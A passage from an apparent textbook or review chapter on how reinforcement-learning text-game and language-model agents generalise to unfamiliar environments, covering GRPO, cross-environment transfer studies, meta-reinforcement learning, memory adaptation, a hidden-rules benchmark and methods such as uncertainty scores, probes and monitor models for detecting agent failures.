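| Word vectors | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| ALBERT, fixed | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| RoBERTa, fixed | 0.70 | 0.53 |

Agents using the hash function and the word vectors did equally well with familiar vocabulary, although the hash function carries no information about meaning. With new vocabulary, the hash agent lost about three-quarters of its score and the word-vector agent about a quarter. A good score on familiar text is therefore no evidence that an agent uses what the words mean. Of the two language models, RoBERTa scored higher with familiar words and ALBERT with new ones.

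Gruppi and colleagues then used game rewards to fine-tune the language models' weights. These agents scored substantially lower, even during training. The researchers attribute this to the models losing associations from their original training, and to the rest of the agent having to learn from numbers that kept changing for the same text as the model changed.

A robustness test kept the task the same and changed only the descriptions, either with a paraphrasing program or by swapping words for synonyms and more general terms. In *Zork*, the agent with a fixed RoBERTa model scored about as well as before. The fine-tuned agent's score fell, and the agent with the hash function could no longer score. The fixed model was also robust to rewording in the household games.

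A plot of RoBERTa's word representations suggests how the damage occurred. After fine-tuning on *Zork*, "bloody axe" moved closer to "kitchen", because the two appear close together in a part of the game that earns a reward. "Egg" and "nest" moved away from "chicken", a word the game never uses. These changes capture facts about one game at the expense of general English. However, Gruppi and colleagues did not show that these particular shifts caused the lower scores.

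Fine-tuning can also help. Chen and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which a text-game agent performed better with a fully fine-tuned BERT than with a frozen one, though it trained more slowly. The results of Gruppi and colleagues come from small models, a few training runs and one way of connecting the model to the agent. The imitation agent in the cooking games also lost its earlier skill during reinforcement learning, so the risk of forgetting isn't specific to language models. Neither study shows that forgetting is unavoidable.

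None of these agents could use broad knowledge of language to decide what to do. Zelinka's agent had learned about its 5,567 words only from the rewards of six games. Later agents that used BERT or RoBERTa could tell that two words had related meanings, but they still had to learn from game rewards which commands were sensible. People, by contrast, know before playing the kitchen game that someone who asks for a pear doesn't want an apple.

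## Language-model agents in unfamiliar environments

A large language model acquires general knowledge before it plays any game, by learning to predict the next word in a vast amount of human writing. A developer can turn it into an agent by giving it the game's text and carrying out the commands it writes. Reinforcement learning can then make the agent much better at a particular game, but it may also replace general knowledge with behavior that works only in that game, as fine-tuning seems to have done to smaller models in earlier text games.

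### Reinforcement learning over many steps

A language-model agent usually writes a short passage of reasoning and then a command. The environment's reply goes into a record of the episode, which the model reads before writing again. The model writes in tokens (words or parts of words) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its policy π(a | s) is the probability that it writes the text a given the record s.

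PPO, which trained most of the game agents in earlier sections, needs a critic to estimate the value of each state. Researchers who train language models often avoid the cost of a critic with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same task:

1. The agent attempts the task N times, often eight.
2. Attempt i earns a reward Rᵢ, usually one number for success and 0 for failure.
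3. The algorithm gives each attempt an advantage, Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards).
4. It makes the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the tokens in the other attempts less likely.

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, write the quantity to maximise for each piece of text as

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A),

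minus a penalty β · KL(π ‖ π_ref). Here ρ is the text's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it. With ε = 0.2, making successful text more than 20% likelier in one update brings no further benefit. The penalty discourages the policy from drifting away from a reference model, usually the one that training started from.

Suppose two of eight attempts in the original kitchen bring back the apple and earn 1 point each. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the successful attempts have an advantage of 1.73 and the others have −0.58. Every token in an attempt is assigned that attempt's advantage. If a successful attempt included a needless second "open fridge", training makes that command more likely too.

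Once all eight attempts succeed, every advantage in GRPO is 0, so the reward no longer changes the agent's policy. An agent trained only in the original kitchen reaches that point whether it reads the instruction or fetches the apple regardless of what it says.

### What "unseen" means after pretraining

A language model's pretraining text may describe the test environment or a very similar one, so researchers cannot list everything the model has already encountered, the way they could list an agent's training levels in CoinRun. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu et al., 2026) notes that models may already know the public adventure games in Jericho. An agent that solves the first *Zork* game without practice may be recalling a walkthrough.

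A scenario that is absent from a language model's reinforcement learning can still appear in its pretraining text, or in the example episodes that some developers use to prepare a model for reinforcement learning. Most studies guarantee only that their test scenarios are absent from the reinforcement learning, so their test scores reflect both what the model already knew and what reinforcement learning added or removed.

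The generalisation gap doesn't show whether reinforcement learning improved or worsened a model's performance in a new environment. If an agent scores 80 in its training environment and 30 in a new one, the gap is 50, whether the model scored 20 or 40 in the new environment before training. Measuring the effect of training requires comparing the agent's score in the new environment with the same model's score there before reinforcement learning.

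### Training in one environment and testing in others

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) used two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. They trained each with GRPO in one of five text environments and tested it in all five. In WebShop, the agent must find and buy a product that fits a description. In SearchQA, it answers questions using a search engine, and in TextCraft, it crafts items from Minecraft. ALFWorld is a house full of everyday objects, and BabyAI is a grid world.

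The next table gives the larger model's scores out of 100, averaged over eight attempts per task.

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No environment | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | **86.5** | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | **46.1** | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | **80.9** | 31.5 | 78.0 |
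| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | **92.0** | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | **88.8** |

Training raised scores by an average of 41 points in the training environment and 3.4 points in new ones. Of the 20 scores in new environments, 15 rose and 5 fell. Transfer to harder tasks in the same environment was much stronger. Training the model only on easy WebShop tasks raised its score on the hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5.

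Better search queries plausibly explain some of the gains. In WebShop, the untrained model tended to paste the whole instruction into the search bar. After training in SearchQA, it searched for the key details instead, and its WebShop score rose by 18 points.

The largest loss was also in WebShop, where training in BabyAI cut the score from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues conclude that the agent came to depend on the list. But the smaller model's WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4 after the same training, so a missing list doesn't always cause this failure.

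In one reported example, an agent trained in ALFWorld got stuck on a SearchQA question. It issued almost identical searches, received the same results and eventually failed. An agent trained in SearchQA also failed at first on the same question but made its searches more specific until it recovered.

Liu, Guan and colleagues obtained a less encouraging result with Llama-3.1-8B. They used WebShop, ALFWorld, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and SciWorld, a simulated laboratory whose tasks resemble ALFWorld's but are harder. The model almost never succeeded in SciWorld, so they first trained it to imitate expert episodes from SciWorld and its own episodes from ALFWorld and WebShop. They then trained it with reinforcement learning in one environment at a time, using three random seeds. The table gives success rates in per cent.

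| Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | **82.5** | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | **67.0** | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | **49.8** | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | **38.2** |

In environments not used for reinforcement learning, all 12 scores fell. The paper reports the ALFWorld agent's WebShop score as 30.5 in one place and 17.8 in another, so that drop may be larger than the 30.5 figure implies.

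The two studies disagree even about the same pair of environments. Training in ALFWorld raised the WebShop score by 6 points in Xi and colleagues' study and lowered it by 8 in Liu, Guan and colleagues' study. The models, prompts and starting points all differed. One possible reason for the disagreement is that Xi and colleagues started from a general-purpose model, which could still learn general skills such as writing commands in a valid form. A model that has already practised in most of the test environments may have less to learn and may forget some of what it knew. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Liu, Guan and colleagues also found large losses with a version that had skipped the imitation stage and trained only briefly in WebShop.

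### Properties that predicted transfer

Surface similarity between environments predicted transfer poorly. SciWorld resembles ALFWorld more than Sokoban, but the agent trained in Sokoban kept more of its ability in SciWorld than the one trained in ALFWorld did. Liu, Guan and colleagues instead point to how much text each state contains and how long the tasks take.

| Training environment | Characters per state | Steps per episode | Retention score (lower is better) |
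|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 3 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 5 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 6 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 8 |

The retention score is the sum of an agent's ranks in the other three environments. The two environments with the best scores had text-heavy states and long episodes. But four environments are too few to tell whether these properties or many others explain the result, and Liu, Guan and colleagues call the evidence indicative. They also counted every failed episode as 50 steps, so the number of steps partly reflects how often agents failed.

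An experiment tested one of the two properties directly by adding irrelevant text to the observations in about half of the training episodes. In an ALFWorld task, the added text could describe the colour of the wall or a monitor showing a WebShop page. The goal, available actions and rewards stayed the same.

The extra text mostly reduced the losses. For the WebShop agent in the table above, the success rate in ALFWorld rose from 17.0% to 25.8%, making it the only one of 15 scores in other environments to end higher than before reinforcement learning. Sokoban scores fell slightly in the version of the experiment without imitation. The method resembles varying the background in a video game. It teaches the agent to ignore added text, which helps when the text is irrelevant but not when it contains information the agent needs, such as the apple's location.

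Written reasoning also had a large effect in some cases. Among agents trained in ALFWorld, one that acted without reasoning succeeded in 77% of ALFWorld tasks, and one that reasoned first succeeded in 73%. In WebShop, their success rates were 0.8% and 15.2%, a difference that their ALFWorld results did not predict. Agents trained in WebShop, however, did better in Sokoban without reasoning.

### Unseen household tasks

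ALFWorld also allows a narrower test, in which the house and commands stay familiar but the type of task is new. Its six task types include heating an object and putting it somewhere, cooling an object and putting it somewhere, and finding two objects instead of one. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trained the model Qwen3-4B on four of the six types and held out the cooling and two-object tasks.

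| Method | Heating (in training) | Cooling (unseen) | Two objects (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting, no training | 44.8% | 42.8% | 21.2% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 86.6% | 58.1% | 36.0% |
| Meta-reinforcement learning | 89.5% | 81.0% | 50.2% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning raised success by about 15 percentage points on each of the two unseen task types, much less than the 42-point gain on heating. Cooling differs from heating mainly in the appliance, so an agent that had learned the general procedure should do almost as well on cooling as on heating.

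Meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent to learn from its own attempts. In LaMer, the version by Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, the agent has up to three attempts at each task. After a failure, it writes a reflection on what went wrong, which it reads as part of its input in the next attempt. Its weights don't change between attempts.

An early attempt also gets credit for later success. If g is the return from an action to the end of its own attempt, the training return of an action in attempt n is

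G = g + Σ γᵐ⁻ⁿ g₀⁽ᵐ⁾,

where the sum runs over the later attempts m, g₀⁽ᵐ⁾ is the whole return of attempt m, and γ is 0.6 by default. Suppose an agent in the sticky-door kitchen tries another command after the first pull, fails, and then succeeds on the second attempt by pulling twice. Its first attempt earns 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 instead of 0. Training therefore rewards a failed attempt if it revealed something useful.

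LaMer's advantage often depends on these extra attempts. In WebShop, it succeeded in 67.8% of tasks on the first attempt, compared with 73.4% for the best ordinary method. Within three attempts, it reached 89.1%, compared with 75.2%. The published ALFWorld table omits the number of attempts allowed. If it was three, the 81.0% score for cooling doesn't measure zero-shot transfer as Kirk and colleagues define it, because their definition permits adaptation only within a single episode.

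Small differences between methods in ALFWorld also need caution, because results can vary substantially between runs on the same task (*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, 2025). This variation is unlikely to explain a 23-point difference, but it could explain a few points.

### Raw and adapted memories

The memory-based agents in TextWorld Commonsense copied the pattern of an old command without checking whether it still made sense. Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *MemHarness*, added such a check to a language-model agent based on Qwen2.5-7B. It works as follows:

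1. The agent stores short lessons from earlier episodes, each with the observation that it came from.
2. When it wants help, it retrieves the three most relevant lessons.
3. It compares their original observations with the current one, then keeps, rewrites or rejects the lessons.
4. It chooses a command using the result. If it has rejected everything, it relies on its own reasoning.

GRPO trains all of these steps together, mainly with a reward for completing the task. In the kitchen where the apple is on the table, the agent might retrieve the lesson "look in the fridge for the apple", together with a description that mentioned no apple on the table. The current description does mention one, so the agent has the information to reject the lesson.

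Wu and colleagues tested the agent in ALFWorld houses with new layouts and object positions.

| Agent | Average success |
|---|---|
| Separate agent, trained and tested with raw memories | 76.3% |
| MemHarness agent, given raw memories | 82.4% |
| MemHarness agent, no memory | 83.0% |
| MemHarness agent, adapted memories | 85.9% |

Raw memories changed the same trained agent's score by only 0.6 points. The gap between 76.3% and 83.0% doesn't isolate their effect, because those figures come from agents with different training. The published percentages are consistent with test sets of only 14 to 34 tasks per type, so a single task could account for the 0.6-point difference. Adapting the memories added 3.5 points over using them raw, a larger difference, but still from a small test.

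The no-memory figure is also doubtful. The paper reports identical scores for this agent on all six task types in the familiar and new layouts, so one set may be a copying error. The results suggest that adapting memories helps a little, but they are weak evidence that raw memories hurt performance in new layouts.

### Games with hidden rules

Most of the environments above follow rules that a language model could know from pretraining. *Learn2Play Bench*, from October 2026, instead consists of 20 new text games with unfamiliar or counterintuitive rules. In one game, working hard doesn't earn the player a promotion, but stealing a colleague's lunch helps. The agent has to discover such rules from the replies to its actions, over five or ten episodes per game. Its weights stay fixed, but it can keep information from earlier episodes, so the benchmark measures learning from experience rather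 than zero-shot transfer.

In a control experiment, the model Kimi K3 averaged 31.9 points out of 100 when it started each episode without any memory of the last. Access to the complete record of earlier episodes raised its average to 48.0.

Li and colleagues recruited 21 to 30 college students for each game. The next table compares the students' scores with those of leading agents. The peak score is the highest score in any one episode of a series, and the average covers all episodes.

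| Player | Peak score | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Best human in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 |
| Top three humans in each game | 79.1 | 50.1 |
| Top five humans in each game | 75.1 | 47.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 |

Li and colleagues filled the top row by picking the player with the highest peak score in each game, so it doesn't represent a typical person or any one person. The agents' scores are averages over repeated trials. A fairer summary is that the best agents approached the best of more than 20 people on peak score and did better than them on average score.

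Agents were also more likely than people to repeat a strategy that had partly worked. In games that stayed the same, consecutive action sequences had an average similarity of 0.66 for agents and 0.54 for the top three humans. After a worse episode, agents set a new personal best in the next one 22% of the time, compared with 33% for these three people.

Some lessons were also too broad. In a game about combining ingredients into gems, one agent failed with one combination and then wrote itself a rule against many others, including one that would have worked. An agent that keeps the raw record can check it and correct such a mistake.

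In half the games, the characters, objects or layout change from episode to episode while the underlying rules stay the same. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 4.9 points per episode when the same game repeated, but by only 2.2 when its details changed. Claude Opus 5's improvement fell much less, from 4.1 points per episode to 3.5. Some of the weaker systems kept choosing the same position in a menu after the menu had changed, which resembles the fixed script in the kitchen. The stronger systems were better at working out why an action had succeeded.

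ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, also places agents in unfamiliar interactive environments. Its environments are visual, so performance depends partly on a model's skill with images, as Li and colleagues point out. *Learn2Play Bench* uses only text.

Its scores also depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to a game and manages what the model sees. GPT-5.6 Sol's peak score rose from 57.0 in OpenCode to 74.3 in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. The strongest systems can do well in unfamiliar games, but their scores reflect both the model and the harness. The models in the two transfer studies were far smaller than those in these systems, so their losses may not predict how a leading system would behave.

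An agent can win a game without understanding much of its environment. In *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had agents complete tasks in TextWorld games and then answer questions about the rooms and objects. GPT-5.1 completed 69% of the tasks and answered 50% of the questions correctly, while Qwen3-32B completed 34% and answered 59% correctly. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the correct answers depend on what each agent had a chance to observe.

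All four models in the study did worst on hidden properties, such as whether a box is locked, when they could reread their full history. An agent learns such a property only by interacting with the object, for example by trying to open the box.

### Scores based on the agent's own text

An operator could ask for an alarm when a language-model agent meets something unfamiliar. Much recent work instead tries to predict when the agent will fail, often from how uncertain it is about its own words. For a step with L tokens y₁, …, y_L, *ReDAct* (2026) defines three scores, which it uses in ALFWorld and a grid world to decide when the agent should defer:

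- Sequence score: −Σ ln p(yᵢ)
- Average score: −(1/L) Σ ln p(yᵢ)
- Mean entropy: (1/L) Σ H(yᵢ)

Here p(yᵢ) is the probability of token yᵢ given everything before it, and H(yᵢ) is the entropy of the model's distribution over possible tokens at position i.

Suppose an agent writes 50 tokens and gives 49 of them a probability of 0.99. The other token is the name of the fruit, and the agent gives "apple" and "pear" a probability of 0.5 each. The sequence score is 1.19, compared with 0.50 if every token had a probability of 0.99. But 118 tokens at 0.99 would also score 1.19, because the sum grows with length. Averaging over tokens removes the effect of length, but the uncertain word then raises the score only from 0.010 to 0.024. *SAFE* (2025), which studies failures in robots that follow spoken or written instructions, also uses the highest entropy of any token. Here that would be 0.69, so the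 uncertain word would stand out.

These scores need the model's token probabilities, which the companies behind many leading models don't provide. A user can instead ask the agent how confident it is. *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) compares 14 scores computed at every step, including one obtained by asking the model whether its own output is true.

An episode produces an uncertainty score at every step, and *Last Step Matters* (2026) considers ways to combine these scores, such as taking their mean or using only the last. If the scores in a four-step episode are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, the mean is only 0.3. The last score gives a clearer warning, but it may come too late to prevent failure. The study, which includes a Chinese-language test of web browsing, concludes that early uncertainty cannot predict failure in long tasks.

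Another approach is to sample several actions from the model and measure how much they disagree. If seven of ten samples are "open fridge" and three are "take apple from table", the entropy is

−0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3 ≈ 0.61.

One way to estimate a language-model agent's uncertainty is to sample several actions at the same step and measure how much they disagree. If ten sampled actions all agree, the disagreement is 0. A good version of this measure counts "open fridge" and "open the refrigerator" as the same action. *From Uncertainty to Action* leaves sampling out because it needs several generations at every step.

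Reinforcement learning may also weaken this signal. Jiang and colleagues sampled several complete episodes per task and measured how much they varied. The untrained model's episodes varied most, and LaMer preserved more of that variety than ordinary reinforcement learning did. If an agent has learned to choose the same route every time, its samples will rarely disagree, even when the route is wrong.

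A probe reads the network's internal activations instead of its words. The simplest kind computes

p(failure) = σ(w · h + b),

where h is a list of activations, σ is the logistic function, and training sets the weights w and b from labelled episodes. Because it needs no additional text, a probe can be much cheaper than sampling. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) cites a system that uses a series of probes to abort doomed episodes early, and another that uses them to detect false statements.

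A probe may have access to more relevant information than a detector built on the CoinRun agent's features, because a pretrained model probably still represents the word "pear" even if that word never affected the reward. But the probe learns which activations matter from its examples. If none of them includes a changed instruction, its training won't have taught it to respond to one.

A second language model can also monitor the agent. *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026) includes instructions for such a monitor in ALFWorld. The monitor reads the agent's reasoning, actions and observations turn by turn and looks for signs of failure, such as repeated failed actions or handling the wrong object.

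### A new wording and a new request

The reworded kitchen and the pear kitchen show how these methods differ. Suppose an agent trained only in the original kitchen handles the word "refrigerator" correctly and succeeds in the reworded kitchen, but confidently takes the apple in the pear kitchen. A useful detector would flag only the second case. The table's entries are predicted from how each method works, not measured. The table includes a density-based score, which compares the text on the screen with text from training, much like the density methods for control tasks.

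| Method | Reworded kitchen | Pear kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities of the command | Silent | Silent, a missed failure |
| Disagreement among sampled commands | Silent | Silent, a missed failure |
| Density of the text on the screen | Alarm, a false one | Alarm |
| Probe trained on failures | Depends on its examples | Depends on its examples |
| Monitor that compares command and instruction | Silent | Alarm, if it notices the mismatch |

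The first two methods measure the agent's uncertainty about which action to take, so they can detect when it is undecided between the apple and the pear, but not when it is ignoring the request. The density score measures how unfamiliar the input is, but it doesn't show which new word matters. Only the monitor compares the action with the goal. It must do so before the environment carries out the command, because taking either fruit ends the episode.

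A monitor of this kind can work without detecting whether the situation is new, but it must interpret the task correctly. If the monitor and the agent come from the same model, they can miss the same problems.

The studies of token probabilities, sampling and probes above try to predict failure, which is different from telling a harmless rewording from a decisive change. *MemHarness* comes closest to measuring the latter. Wu and colleagues had a strong language model make minimal edits to 1,000 current states so that a retrieved lesson no longer applied. They then recorded how the agent handled the lesson, without letting it act.

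| ALFWorld state | Lesson kept unchanged | Lesson adapted | Lesson rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.0% | 53.4% | 0.6% |
| Edited | 37.3% | 56.3% | 6.4% |

The edits made the agent reject the lesson ten times as often, but it still kept the lesson unchanged in more than a third of the edited states. If we treat rejection as the strongest warning, adaptation as a weaker one and no change as none, the table gives an AUROC of about 0.56. The same calculation for WebShop gives about 0.53, and both values are close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

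These figures probably understate what the agent noticed, because adapting a lesson can be the right response to an edit and training never rewarded the agent for raising alarms. The experiment also lacks harmless rewordings for comparison. A full test would pair a game that is only reworded with one in which a decisive word is changed, and would record both whether the agent raised an alarm and what command it gave next.
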